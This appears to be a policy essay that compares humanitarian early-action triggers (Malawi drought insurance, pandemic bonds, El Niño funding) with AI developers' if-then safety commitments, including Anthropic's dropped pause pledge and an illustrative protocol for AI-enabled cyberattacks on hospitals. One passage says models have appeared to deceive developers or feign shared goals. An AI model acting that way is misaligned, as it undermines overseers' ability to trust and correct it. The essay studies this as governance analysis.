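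The omission can reverse a conclusion. The flood trigger in the cost-loss example is for a flood that comes one year in five, or 20 times in 100 years. The trigger fires before 14 of those floods, misses 6, and fires in 8 years without a flood. A response costs 1, early help prevents a loss of 4, and later help prevents a loss of 3. When the trigger misses a flood, the agency sends later help. Suppose a year of readiness costs a tenth as much as a response. That is a reasonable assumption, since six months of readiness in Turkana cost about an eighth of what IRC spent per household on early cash in Nigeria.

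| Net benefit over 100 years | Trigger, with later help after missed floods | Later help only |
|---|---|---|
| 14 floods with a correct alarm | 42 | 28 |
| 6 floods without an alarm | 12 | 12 |
| 8 false alarms | −8 | 0 |
| Readiness | −10 | 0 |
| Total | 36 | 40 |

An evaluator who studied only the correct alarms would rightly find that early help did 50% more good than later help. But over the century, the agency would have done better without the trigger. The trigger would be worth having only if the agency spent less than 6% of the cost of a response on readiness each year.

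The calculation understates the case for early cash in two ways. First, it counts money sent on a false alarm as worthless. If that money did good worth half its cost, the two systems would tie at 40. Second, it assumes that later help needs no preparation, but in practice agencies keep staff and lists for that too. A fair comparison would count only the extra readiness that the trigger requires.

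These costs will matter more if early action grows. In 2024, a group of donors and aid agencies called on donors to aim to spend at least 5% of their humanitarian budgets on early action. Labeille and Kirby put the current share at under half a percent. A tenfold expansion would probably reach places with worse forecasts and rarer disasters, where false alarms and years without a disaster account for more of the cost.

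To do this calculation for a real scheme, an agency would have to record, for every season including uneventful ones, what it spent on readiness, whether the trigger fired, whether the disaster came, and what help people received if the trigger missed it. Collecting enough results could take a century, so the agency would have to estimate the error rates from past forecasts and the advantage of early over later aid from a randomised trial. Bangladesh is probably closest to having these data, with flood records going back to 1987 and a trial that paid some villages a month after others.

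## Why do agreed responses fail to happen?

Agreed help may not arrive even after an agency has paid for years of readiness. The trigger may miss the disaster, the warning may come without the money or authority to act on it, or the people who made the promise may change it before it binds them. These failures need different remedies. For example, better data would have helped Malawi in 2016, but would have done little for the countries that El Niño hit in 2026, which had an accurate forecast but not the money to act on it.

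### Malawi in 2016: the wrong maize

For the 2015/16 season, Malawi's government paid $4.7 million for drought insurance from African Risk Capacity (ARC), an insurer linked to the African Union. *The wrong model for resilience* (Reeves, 2017), a critical report for the charity ActionAid, describes the payout rule. ARC's computer model would use satellite rainfall data to estimate how many people a drought had affected and the cost of helping them. If the estimates passed 1.39 million people and $58.58 million, ARC would pay a share of the cost above $58.58 million, up to $30 million.

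After the rains failed, Malawi's president declared a state of emergency in April 2016. In May, the government and its partners, including UN agencies, estimated that 6.5 million people would need food aid. The south was worst hit, but ARC's model estimated that only 20,594 people would need aid, all of them in the centre of the country, so ARC owed no payout under the policy.

ARC checked the rainfall data and found them accurate, but the model was wrong about the crop. It assumed maize that takes 120–140 days to ripen, while African Risk Capacity (2016) reported that many farmers had switched to a 90-day variety that was especially poorly suited to that season's rainfall pattern. Correcting this one assumption raised the estimate to about 2 million people, and in November ARC announced a payout of about $8.1 million.

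The model probably missed the drought because its design focused on matching past droughts rather than on current farming. Reeves reports that an interim analysis by ARC suggested this. A back-test might well not have caught the mistake, because the old assumption was reasonable for the past droughts.

Malawi's plan expected any payout in May, so that food distribution could start by August, but the money came in January 2017. ARC had no set procedure for reviewing a decision not to pay, which helps to explain the delay. One senior official told Reeves that ARC's secretariat refused a review and that the government then had to make its case to the board. ARC said there was no negotiation, only an agreement to correct the crop. Some of the time went on household surveys that any review would have needed, but a procedure with a deadline could have started them sooner.

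The payout also covered only about 2% of the $395 million the government expected the response to cost. The policy's figures imply a cost of about $42 a person. At that rate, an estimate of 6.5 million people would probably have brought the full $30 million, although the model and the government's survey don't measure quite the same thing.

Malawi did not renew the policy for the next season but later returned to the scheme. AP's *Malawi receives an insurance payout of $11.2 million* (2024) describes a payment after another El Niño drought.

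### Ebola and COVID-19: waiting for proof of a pandemic

The World Bank launched its Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility in 2016 because donors had been slow to fund the Ebola response in West Africa two years earlier. The World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020) describes a cash window, from which a committee could release funds, and an insurance window, which covered up to $425 million and paid only if an outbreak met fixed criteria. Much of the insurance took the form of bonds, whose buyers would lose money if an outbreak met those criteria.

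An Ebola outbreak began in the Democratic Republic of Congo in August 2018 and had killed 2,266 people by April 2020, according to Down To Earth's *United Nations' health arm runs short of $83 million*. The insurance window never paid out for it because the outbreak stayed almost entirely in Congo. The bonds required a set number of confirmed cases or deaths in more than one country, a World Bank official told the journalist Karin Strohecker.

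Artemis, a trade publication on this type of insurance, defends the design by arguing that the facility was built for many kinds of pandemic and that an outbreak in one country didn't qualify. This explains why the rule existed but doesn't show that it suited Ebola, which can kill thousands of people without becoming a pandemic.

The cash window did pay, with the committee approving $20 million in February 2019 and another $30 million that August, according to the World Bank's *Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility Pays Out Additional US$30 Million* (2019). The February payment came about six months into the outbreak, so having a committee did not guarantee speed, but it could respond to a disaster that the fixed criteria had missed.

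COVID-19 eventually met the insurance criteria. At least 12 weeks had to pass from the start of the outbreak, and cases had to be growing exponentially. Developing countries also had to have 250 deaths between them, with 20 or more in each of at least two countries.

| Date in 2020 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 31 March | Cases first meet the growth condition |
| 13 April | The two-week period for measuring growth ends |
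| 17 April | AIR Worldwide, the outside firm that did the calculations, reports that the outbreak meets all the criteria |
| 27 April | The committee divides $195.84 million among 64 countries |
| 30 September | The last of the money has gone out |

The 12-week rule caused most of the delay before the trigger fired. Counted from the end of December 2019, when China reported the first cases, it ruled out any payment before late March. The growth test then added more than two weeks. Both conditions screen out outbreaks that soon die out, which reduces false alarms and presumably made the insurance cheaper, but the wait uses up lead time. Even with a faster trigger, the facility could not have funded anticipatory action, because its rules barred spending on preparedness and excluded countries that an outbreak had not yet reached.

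The World Bank points out that when the trigger conditions were met, the world's poorest countries had reported only 4,653 cases, or 0.62% of the global total. The money was arguably early for them. But those figures imply about 750,000 cases worldwide, and a low count in a poor country may only mean that few people had been tested. The payout exceeded the $107.2 million that donors had paid in premiums, but it averaged about $3 million for each of the 64 countries. The Bank let the insurance lapse in July 2020.

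### The 2026 El Niño: a good forecast and a fifth of the money

El Niño is a warming of the tropical Pacific that returns every few years and shifts rain and drought around the world. It develops slowly enough for forecasters to give months of warning, as they did in 2026. In *The Forecast Worked. The Money Did Not*, a newsletter article on hunger, Roberts (2026) traces what happened to the money.

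| Source of money | Date | Sum | Who it was for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan for Honduras, funded in advance | Trigger fired in March | $4 million | Up to 65,000 people |
| Joint appeal by FAO and the World Food Programme | 18 June | $202 million requested, about $40 million received by 25 September | 8.8 million people in 22 countries |
| Emergency appeal for Honduras | 22 September | $60 million requested | 538,000 people |
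| UN emergency fund | 21 October | More than $50 million | 11 countries |

The plan that already had funding was the first to start. The joint appeal had none, so the forecast only prompted the agencies to ask for money, and each donor could wait for the others, as donors had in Somalia in 2011. The UN's relief chief called the two weeks after 21 October "the critical window to act", which left very little time to spend the emergency fund's money on seed or fodder.

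Honduras also shows that a successful trigger may achieve little. The plan covered at most 12% as many people as the later emergency appeal, and the spring crop failed almost completely across the country's dry region. Planners had fixed the funding before anyone knew how bad the drought would be.

Roberts is arguing for a treaty on funding, and a single appeal doesn't include everything donors gave. In October, a wider count by Oxfam found about $450 million available worldwide to prepare for and respond to this El Niño. That is still far below the roughly $2 billion donors gave after the last comparable one, in 2015–16, when agencies had asked for $5 billion.

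The shortage extends beyond El Niño. Less than 0.5% of humanitarian aid goes to early action, although donors and agencies called for 5% in 2024. All pre-arranged finance makes up less than 2% of humanitarian funding, according to FAO's *UN launches Disaster Risk Financing Platform at COP31* (2026). This category is broader because it includes money that is agreed in advance but arrives after the damage, as Malawi's did.

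The platform that FAO describes, which six UN agencies launched on 12 November 2026, is meant to narrow this gap. It aims to secure access to more than $3 billion in risk financing by 2030 and to protect 75 million people, or about $40 per person. The money is not yet in a fund. The agencies plan to work closely with insurers, and two agencies have already taken out policies to back their early action. Insurance can make a small budget go further in a bad year, but it brings back the problem Malawi had, because a policy pays only if its trigger fires.

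Someone must also have the authority to use the money. Even after ARC had agreed to pay Malawi, it would not release the funds until it had approved the government's spending plan. For an AI developer, authority is probably a harder problem than money, because the developer can usually afford to respond to a worrying test result, but its own leaders decide whether to halt.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

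A trigger can't prompt the agreed response if the organisation that set it has already rewritten it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, removed that language. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, compares the two versions.

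| | Old policy | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards for the next level are not ready | Pause development and deployment | No commitment to pause |
| Existing ASL-3 safeguards | Required | Still required |
| Security against theft by the most capable states | Required at a later level | Recommended for the whole industry |
| What rivals do | A footnote allowed weaker safeguards if rivals lacked similar ones | Anthropic adds stronger safeguards if rivals do, or if it has a clear lead |
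| Public reporting | Reports on individual models | Also an overall risk report every three to six months, and a list of non-binding safety goals |

Anthropic's main argument is that pausing is a collective action problem. If one company paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", according to Anthropic's policy, quoted in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026). The company that paused would fall behind and could no longer do safety research at the frontier. Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

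This argument assumes that rivals are unlikely to slow down in response, and that the world is safer with Anthropic at the frontier than without it. The second assumption is hard to test, and any developer could believe it about itself. In the model of a pause described earlier, a catastrophe was about four times as likely when only the leading company paused as when everyone did. That supports the view that a joint pause is much better than a lone one, but it doesn't show that a lone pause is worse than none.

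Anthropic (2026) gives three further reasons:

- **Ambiguous thresholds.** Its models pass most of the quick biology tests, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing doesn't show that the risk is high. Laboratory trials take so long that newer models are out by the time they finish.
- **Politics.** Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments to act. Instead, governments gave priority to competitiveness and growth.
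- **Safeguards beyond one company's reach.** The research organisation RAND describes a security standard against the most capable attackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined its later levels loosely enough to comply, but it thought this would undermine the purpose of the policy.

Relief agencies face ambiguous thresholds too, as the Jamuna team did when it had to confirm its trigger. Anthropic had acted on an ambiguous result with Opus 4 in 2025. The company was therefore willing to act despite uncertainty about the threshold when the response was manageable, but it treated that uncertainty as a reason to change the policy when the response might have been a pause.

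### The critics and the replies

The harshest critics think the promise never meant anything. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the policy empty in a comment quoted in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, and says he would feel betrayed if he had ever believed in it.

Williams and Freund are more sympathetic, but they still see losses. A company would have faced heavy public scrutiny for breaking a promise to pause, but it probably won't for releasing a model after publishing a report that admits to high risk. Other developers copied Anthropic's first policy and may now copy its retreat without adding the new reports. Anthropic also still sets its own goals and judges its own progress in most cases. They add that if collective action is the problem, the company should be pushing harder for regulation.

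Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, accepts in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people had the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast". But he points out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and had warned in the text that it might do so if rivals made no similar commitments. Williams and Freund agree that this exception existed but say that Anthropic failed to correct the impression. The exception had also grown, from applying only in an "extreme emergency" in the 2023 version, such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe, to applying in the next version if a rival was about to reach one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

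Williams and Freund side with the revision because they think the alternatives were worse. Anthropic could have kept the promise and either paused, and so fallen behind, or used the exception, which would have rewarded it for arguing that its models added little risk. They prefer an honest statement of what the company will do. The old policy also gave the company a reason not to declare a threshold crossed, because doing so could trigger a pause.

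But that flaw comes from letting the company judge its own threshold. Instead of dropping the pause, Anthropic could have kept it and let an outside party decide whether a model had crossed the threshold and whether the exception applied. This would have been a much bigger concession, and it's unclear who could have done the job in February 2026. Anthropic argued that no well-established organisations existed to do even a broad outside review of its reports.

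Some critics argue more broadly that the industry has already passed the thresholds that people would have set a few years ago. Someone writing an if-then commitment in 2020 might have promised to pause if a model deceived its developers or pretended to share their goals. Models have since done things that at least look like this. These critics want companies to act as though they had made such promises and pause until safety researchers agree on what safeguards are needed.

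The argument is strong against a company that moves its thresholds each time a model approaches them. It is weaker as a rule for deciding when to pause, because nobody wrote those commitments down, and anyone choosing them now knows which ones models have passed. A 2020 threshold could also be out of date, like the 120-day maize. Researchers have since learned that a model may behave deceptively in a contrived test and still be safe enough for some uses. A fairer version of the argument would ask developers to publish their reasons whenever they loosen a threshold, including what evidence has changed since they set it.

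People also disagree about whether these policies were worth the effort. Critics say safety researchers spent years on company promises when they could have campaigned for laws that slow AI down directly, such as limits on new data centres. Defenders reply that campaigns for a direct slowdown achieved even less, while testing models and adding safeguards spread to other companies and into the laws of California, New York and the EU. They can both be right about the record, because the laws include the reporting but not the pause.

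### A delay that no trigger required

Nine months after dropping its commitment to pause, Anthropic delayed pretraining, the main stage of training, for its next model. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November 2026 that pretraining would move from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The company wanted better security for the model's weights and better alignment, meaning that the model reliably behaves as its developers intend. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces his statement that no incident prompted the delay. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from work on more capable models to projects that include alignment.

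The delay counts against the view that a company will never slow down without a binding rule. It also counts against the strongest form of the collective-action argument, since Anthropic decided that it could wait six weeks alone. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

The AI Futures Project estimates a much smaller effect. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports that in the group's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, mainly because Anthropic's other research continues. The group thinks this is slightly too low. The estimate doesn't measure any safety gained during the delay. Six weeks of security work could be valuable even if the next dangerous capability arrives on nearly the same date, but outsiders would need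 to know what the work achieved to judge that.

Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, not to use each new frontier model for research on more capable models until 14 days after training it. Lifland expects this to matter more. Keeping the promise through a period of rapid automation would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) considers this hopelessly short and compares it to a driver slowing from 90 km/h to 85 in thick fog near a cliff.

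In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, but adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely. This is an if-then promise too, but it has no threshold, and Anthropic decides whether the condition holds. The November delay had the same weakness, because nobody outside the company could demand it or object if Anthropic ended it early.

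### What makes a promise harder to abandon?

People sometimes arrange in advance to lose something if they break a promise, or to hand the decision to somebody else. Economists call this a commitment device. Disaster finance uses several, and each has a possible equivalent in AI.

| Device | Example in disaster finance | Possible AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Money paid in | The $4 million set aside for Honduras | A deposit that the developer loses if it breaks its promise, or safeguards that it pays for in advance |
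| A contract | The pandemic bonds | An agreement that rivals or customers can enforce in court |
| An outside decision-maker | AIR Worldwide's calculation | A licensed tester or regulator that decides whether a model has crossed the threshold |

Paying into a fund in advance works for disaster relief because donors give up the money before the disaster. If officials then do nothing, the money still goes to flood victims, whereas under an appeal the donor keeps it unless an official acts to release it. An AI developer gives something up only when the trigger fires, but with a deposit it would bear part of the cost earlier.

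The deposit would have to be large, though. Suppose that a developer gains *V* by breaking its promise, loses *R* in reputation, and forfeits a deposit *D* if somebody proves the breach, which happens with probability *q*. The developer has a financial reason to keep its promise only if

*R* + *qD* > *V*.

The invented six-month halt in the cost-loss example cost $20 billion. If breaking the promise to halt would do $5 billion of damage to the company's reputation, the deposit would have to exceed $30 billion if outsiders could prove half of all breaches, or $15 billion if they could prove every breach. The example's $50 million of safeguards would need no deposit, because the reputational damage is already a hundred times their cost. This fits what Anthropic did in February 2026, when it kept the safeguards it could afford and dropped the pause.

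A smaller step would be to fund the response early. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could commit to a minimum level of staffing or investment for its safety goals. This would shorten a halt but not force one, and outsiders could check the spending long before any trigger was met.

Contracts help because neither side can change them alone. When COVID-19 met the criteria, the bondholders had no vote on whether to pay. But Anthropic can change its policy alone, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more versions between April and July. Even if most of those edits were minor, a promise is weak if the company can revise it faster than it trains a model. A company could bind itself more tightly by announcing that any weakening of its policy will take effect only after a year. By then, it would probably have trained its next model under the old rule.

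A contract among rivals could also address the collective-action problem if it took effect only once all the leading developers had signed. Competition law might be an obstacle, and the agreement would need a way to check compliance. There is some support for coordination inside the companies. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies describe intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally and ask the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing down together.

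California's law already makes company promises slightly more binding, but because each company writes its own framework, the law does more to stop companies from breaking their promises than from weakening them.

Outside decision-makers matter most when the penalty is heavy, because a large deposit without them could lead a developer to distort its test results. The World Bank avoided this problem by having AIR Worldwide apply the criteria to data from the World Health Organization. Anthropic has begun working with outside evaluators with roughly an employee's access, which is a start, but their job is to assess the company's safety practices, not to stop a training run.

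Amodei proposes that governments should have the power to block releases and internal training that pose an unacceptable risk. Lifland supports this but expects disputes over judgement calls, because nobody yet knows how to measure the risk well. He still prefers it to letting companies weigh the risks and benefits of their own work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that developers should also remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Liability gives developers a reason to take care without anyone having to define a threshold. However, Mowshowitz doesn't think it is enough alone, and a court can only award damages after the harm has happened.

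Making a commitment binding also makes its errors harder to correct. Malawi's drought insurance contract held African Risk Capacity (ARC) to a model that was wrong by a factor of about a hundred. In November 2016 the German government, one of ARC's main backers, was still insisting that the case must not set a precedent for negotiating payouts. A binding AI trigger would need an appeals process with an outside reviewer and a deadline. The agreed precautions should stay in force during the review, or a developer could avoid them by appealing.

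## Which of these lessons can be used to design AI triggers?

The lessons about preparation apply best to AI. A government or developer can set money aside, name the person who must act and rule out any response that can't be finished in time, much as the agencies on the Jamuna did. The case for tolerating false alarms applies less well, because it depends on aid that leaves people better off even if no flood comes, whereas many AI responses restrict what somebody can do.

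### Has anyone made this comparison?

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a detailed comparison of humanitarian triggers and AI triggers, though a few works touch on it. *AI for Anticipatory Action* (2023) connects the two fields, but it treats AI as a tool for forecasting the effects of disasters rather than as the hazard.

In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) looks for lessons in nuclear safety, pandemic preparedness and critical infrastructure. Mengesha mentions flood warnings only in passing, citing the simulation by Sawada and colleagues to support the claim that false alarms erode credibility. That claim is only an assumption in the simulation.

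*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to comparing AI triggers with humanitarian early action. It fits if-then commitments into the emergency system that China already uses for natural disasters and epidemics. However, it is about that administrative system, not relief money released on a forecast.

Which lessons carry over is therefore still a matter of argument, and two differences between floods and AI matter most.

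### A hazard that somebody controls

An AI developer decides when to train a model and who may use it, whereas the Red Cross can't make a river rise more slowly. If no warning is both early and reliable enough, the developer can therefore delay the hazard, an option that Thompson and Gibbins don't list for relief agencies. For example, if a safeguard takes six months to build and the tests give two months' notice, the developer can hold the model back for the other four.

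It can also shrink the hazard by limiting access. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, estimate the yearly harm from each type of cyberattack as

expected harm = *s* × *N* × *P* × *h*,

where *N* is the number of attempted attacks, *P* the chance that one succeeds, *h* the harm from each success and *s* the model's exposure. Exposure is 1 if anyone can use the model through the developer's service. It is lower if only approved users have access, and it can be above 1 if anyone can download the weights.

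They apply this to Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026. On their central assumptions, a model that capable would add less than $1 billion of expected harm a year only if its exposure fell to about 1.5% of the level under public access. That implies roughly $67 billion a year with no restrictions. The inputs are their own illustrative guesses, so the dollar figures deserve little weight. An AI trigger still has to take account of how the developer plans to release the model, because the same ability can be tolerable under one kind of release but not another.

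The developer's control also makes the measurements less trustworthy. A developer can choose an easy test or adjust a model until it scores just under the threshold, whereas a river doesn't respond to a flood threshold. Relief agencies can often follow a written threshold without asking who produced the forecast, but an AI trigger needs outside testers and tests that the developer hasn't seen. The developer may also profit from ignoring the result, so the commitment devices described earlier matter more for AI than for relief.

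Past records are also less useful for designing AI triggers. The Climate Centre's *Future fit anticipatory action* advises relief planners not to rely solely on historical data, because risks are changing. AI planners have hardly any historical data, and the hazard changes with each new model.

For everyone except the developer, however, AI is much more like a flood. A hospital can't stop a company from releasing a model. Once the weights are public, the company can't control the model either, because users can copy it and strip out its safeguards. The humanitarian lessons therefore apply most directly to governments, hospitals and software maintainers, who have to prepare for a hazard they didn't create.

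### Help or restraint

Unlike most humanitarian triggers, which give people something they want, most AI triggers require a developer to accept burdens such as the tighter security, limits on use and monitoring that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) mentions.

The case for tolerating false alarms is weaker for halting AI training than for giving cash aid. A family that receives cash before a flood that never comes still has the cash, but a developer that halts training over a false alarm gets little in return unless its staff use the time for safety work. A halt therefore needs stronger evidence.

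It also weakens the lesson that setting money aside makes the response happen. Donors' money was enough to start work on the Jamuna because nobody had a reason to refuse the help. A fund can't make a company switch off a product. That takes a law or a contract, and a way for the company to appeal.

Political support may also be less durable. Karnofsky argues that if-then commitments can appeal both to people who expect dangerous AI soon and to people who doubt it, because the doubters expect the commitments to require little beyond testing. That agreement is easy to keep while the threshold looks distant, but once a model gets close, the doubters face a real burden and have a reason to renegotiate.

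Some responses to AI do resemble aid, however.

| Response | Benefit if no AI-enabled attack comes | Main cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Patch software | Ordinary criminals can't use the same flaws | Staff time, and systems that a rushed patch breaks |
| Warn hospitals | Hospitals find out whether their backups work | Staff time, and perhaps less attention to the next warning |
| Fund defenders | More security staff and better tools | Money that could have gone elsewhere |
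| Restrict a model's cyber features | Little | Legitimate users lose a tool, including defenders who use it to find flaws |
| Halt training | More time for safety work | Lost revenue and a smaller lead over rivals |

The humanitarian evidence on low-regret action is most relevant to the first three rows. Even there, it supports the general approach but not any particular estimate, because trials of cash for families can't show how much an early patch is worth to a hospital. A patch can also do harm, as in July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world.

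### Proposals for AI emergencies

*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) argues that governments should not decide which capabilities they need by ranking threats by likelihood, because experts' forecasts about AI differ too widely. It gives the example of the UK, where an influenza pandemic topped the national risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations didn't allow for people spreading a virus without symptoms, as happened with COVID-19.

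Their alternative starts with a deliberately varied set of scenarios. For each one, raters ask whether the government would need a given ability, whether it could deploy that ability in time without preparation, and whether the response would fail without it. They then score how effective the ability would be and how much harm it might do to others. The second question resembles the relief planner's test of whether anyone can finish an action before the flood.

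In a pilot, the team rated 13 of 65 abilities. All but one generally needed advance preparation. Some scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system required 12 of the 13 at once, so lacking just one could ruin the response. Coordination abilities, such as mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries, ranked near the top under most decision rules. The exception was a rule that counted only abilities that could change the course of the crisis. Mobilising institutions met that test in 4% of scenarios, and containing a deployed model met it in 32%.

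These rankings are tentative because the researchers rated the abilities themselves and no ability had more than two ratings. The method also excludes triggers by design, so it identifies what a government should be able to do but not when to spend money on it.

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the policy institute Chatham House, calls for triggers that automatically activate governments' emergency powers under pre-defined conditions. Officials could then demand data from companies, temporarily restrict AI systems and open international channels, within limits set by courts and transparency rules. The paper argues that rivalry between the US and China makes binding global rules close to impossible for now, but that a crisis could briefly make them possible. It also recommends shutdown switches, ways to distribute patches,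 and response teams that work across borders.

Wilkinson and colleagues also recommend drafting agreements before a crisis. Their precedent is a US-led proposal to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, a group of gases used in cooling. The text was ready years before countries adopted the Kigali Amendment in 2016. This is good evidence for drafting early but no evidence for automatic triggers, because governments still had to agree to the draft. The paper also doesn't set the values at which the emergency powers would activate.

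China already has much of the administrative structure for AI triggers. Its National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Chinese emergency law has separate phases for preparing, watching for warning signs, responding and rebuilding. Zhang and colleagues argue that if-then commitments fit the first two phases, and they want regulators to require leading developers to make these commitments.

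A voluntary Chinese framework from July 2025, written by the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI, has two levels, much like readiness and activation triggers. Under it, a model approaching a "yellow line" should get more protection and oversight, and crossing a "red line" can lead to limits on its development or release. But voluntary promises have a poor record. Three Chinese companies promised at the 2024 Seoul AI summit to publish safety frameworks, and Zhang and colleagues report that none had done so. Western companies broke the same promise, which is part of the argument for a legal requirement.

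Mengesha would extend the duty to plan beyond developers to cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies. They would also file if-then plans with a public registry, stating their thresholds, actions and resources. They could post bonds that they would lose if they failed to act when their trigger was met. One argument for the registry is that, in experiments on climate cooperation, people stopped contributing when they didn't know where the dangerous threshold lay. Mengesha accepts that organisations might file impressive plans that they can't carry out.

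Anterola and colleagues come closest to proposing a numerical trigger. Their lowest cyber threshold fires when a model completes a 32-step simulated attack on a company network within a fixed computing budget. GPT-5.5 did this in 2 of 10 attempts and Claude Mythos Preview in 6 of 10, so models had already passed the threshold by April 2026. To stop one lucky run from firing the trigger, the rule requires the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero. But with the type of interval they chose, a single success always puts the lower end above zero, so one lucky run would still fire the trigger.

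### An illustrative protocol for attacks on hospitals

The illustrative protocol below combines these ideas with the humanitarian lessons. It covers AI-enabled cyberattacks on hospitals in one country. The numbers are invented, and no government has adopted the protocol.

| Part | Rule |
|---|---|
| Danger level | Cyberattacks force ten hospitals to turn away emergency patients for at least 24 hours in the same week |
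| Readiness trigger | Outside testers get a model through an attack on a mock hospital network in at least 3 of 10 runs, after spending a week trying to get round its public safeguards |
| Activation trigger for help | Investigators link break-ins at two hospitals or suppliers within 14 days |
| Activation trigger for restriction | Investigators link five break-ins and find that the attackers used the developer's own service |
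| Who decides | The national cyber agency's duty officer for help, and a named regulator for restriction |
| Funds set aside | $4 million a year for preparation, and $40 million for two responses |
| Stop rule | Help stops if the break-ins prove unrelated or 14 days pass without another; a restriction ends after 14 days unless the regulator renews it |
| Backstop | The duty officer can release $20 million if the danger level is reached, or is clearly close, without a trigger |
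| Published review | Within 60 days of every alarm or missed event, and once a year otherwise |

The danger level describes harm to patients because the protocol is meant to prevent that harm. The readiness trigger is based on the model as the public would get it. The December 2026 results on Zero Energy would not activate it because the testers had switched off the models' cyber safeguards.

The triggers for help and restriction are based on the number of break-ins, not on another capability test. They resemble the drought trigger in Niger, which fired after the rains had failed but before people went hungry. Help can start even if the readiness trigger never fired, as on the Jamuna River.

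Each action has to fit the time available.

| Action | Trigger | Time needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update contact lists, test backups, sign contracts with response teams and draft the legal order | Readiness | 60 days | $4 million a year |
| Warn hospitals and tell them what to do | Help | 2 hours | $1 million |
| Send response teams | Help | 1 day | $7 million |
| Patch or disconnect vulnerable systems | Help | 3 days | $12 million |
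| Switch off the model's cyber features for unapproved users | Restriction | 1 day | $100 million |

Help and restriction have separate triggers because they cost different amounts. Suppose an attack at the danger level does $1 billion of harm, counting deaths and delayed treatment. Help costs $20 million and prevents $200 million of that harm if sent before the attack, or $120 million if sent after. Sending help early prevents an extra $80 million of harm, so it is worthwhile when the probability of such an attack is above 20 / (20 + 80), or 20%.

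Early help still leaves $800 million of harm if the event occurs. A restriction that costs $100 million and prevents a quarter of that harm would save $200 million, so it is worthwhile only if the probability of the event is above 50%. Two linked break-ins are used as a proxy for the 20% probability and five for the 50%, but nobody has the data to check whether either count matches its probability.

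The two responses also need different standards of proof. Investigators may take weeks to establish whether attackers used AI, and a hospital needs help either way, so the trigger for help doesn't require proof that AI was used. The trigger for a restriction does require that proof, because a restriction burdens a particular company and would achieve nothing if the attackers were running a downloaded model on their own machines. A judge would review the restriction order within three days, and it would stay in force until then.

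The duty officer only checks whether the break-ins meet the rule and doesn't decide whether help is a good idea. An official who had to make that choice would face the same incentive to wait as the donors in Somalia did.

### Paying for the protocol

AI developers could pay for the fund through a levy. Humanitarian relief has no equivalent, because nobody profits from causing hazards such as heavy rain. The fund needs separate budgets for setting up the system and for the response, which Development Initiatives' *Falling short?* calls "build" and "fuel" money. With a single budget, officials would be tempted to cut preparation in a quiet year. Most of the fuel money would go unused in a typical year, as is normal in relief. Chatham House reports that agencies released $111 million of the $248 million available in 2024.

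Insurance could eventually help the fund cover more, but probably not yet. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) explains that AI has no market in catastrophe bonds, the kind of insurance behind the pandemic facility, because nobody has agreed on a measurable trigger. An outage at an AI company, for example, may not reflect how much its customers lose. *AI Governance through Markets* (2025) points to the same mismatch in the CrowdStrike failure. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) adds that bonds can't replace setting standards and auditing companies.

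The protocol could easily cost more than it is worth. Suppose its triggers catch half of all attacks at the danger level, and half of its alarms are false. For every attack it catches, it prevents an extra $80 million of harm but also raises one false alarm, which wastes $20 million. It gains nothing from the attacks it misses, so the average gain across all attacks is $30 million each. If preparation costs $4 million a year, the protocol breaks even if attacks at that level happen about once every seven or eight years.

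Nobody knows whether attacks on that scale are that frequent. The cost of preparation is also likely to be permanent, because attackers keep a capable model once they have it, whereas a river falls after a flood. The readiness stage could end only if defences improved enough that the same model failed the test.

### Case one: a false alarm

A new model gets through the mock hospital network in 4 of 10 test runs, which fires the readiness trigger. The cyber agency spends the next two months testing backups and signing contracts. Some weeks later, two hospitals report break-ins in the same week. Both hospitals use the same appointments software, so investigators treat the break-ins as linked, and the duty officer releases $20 million.

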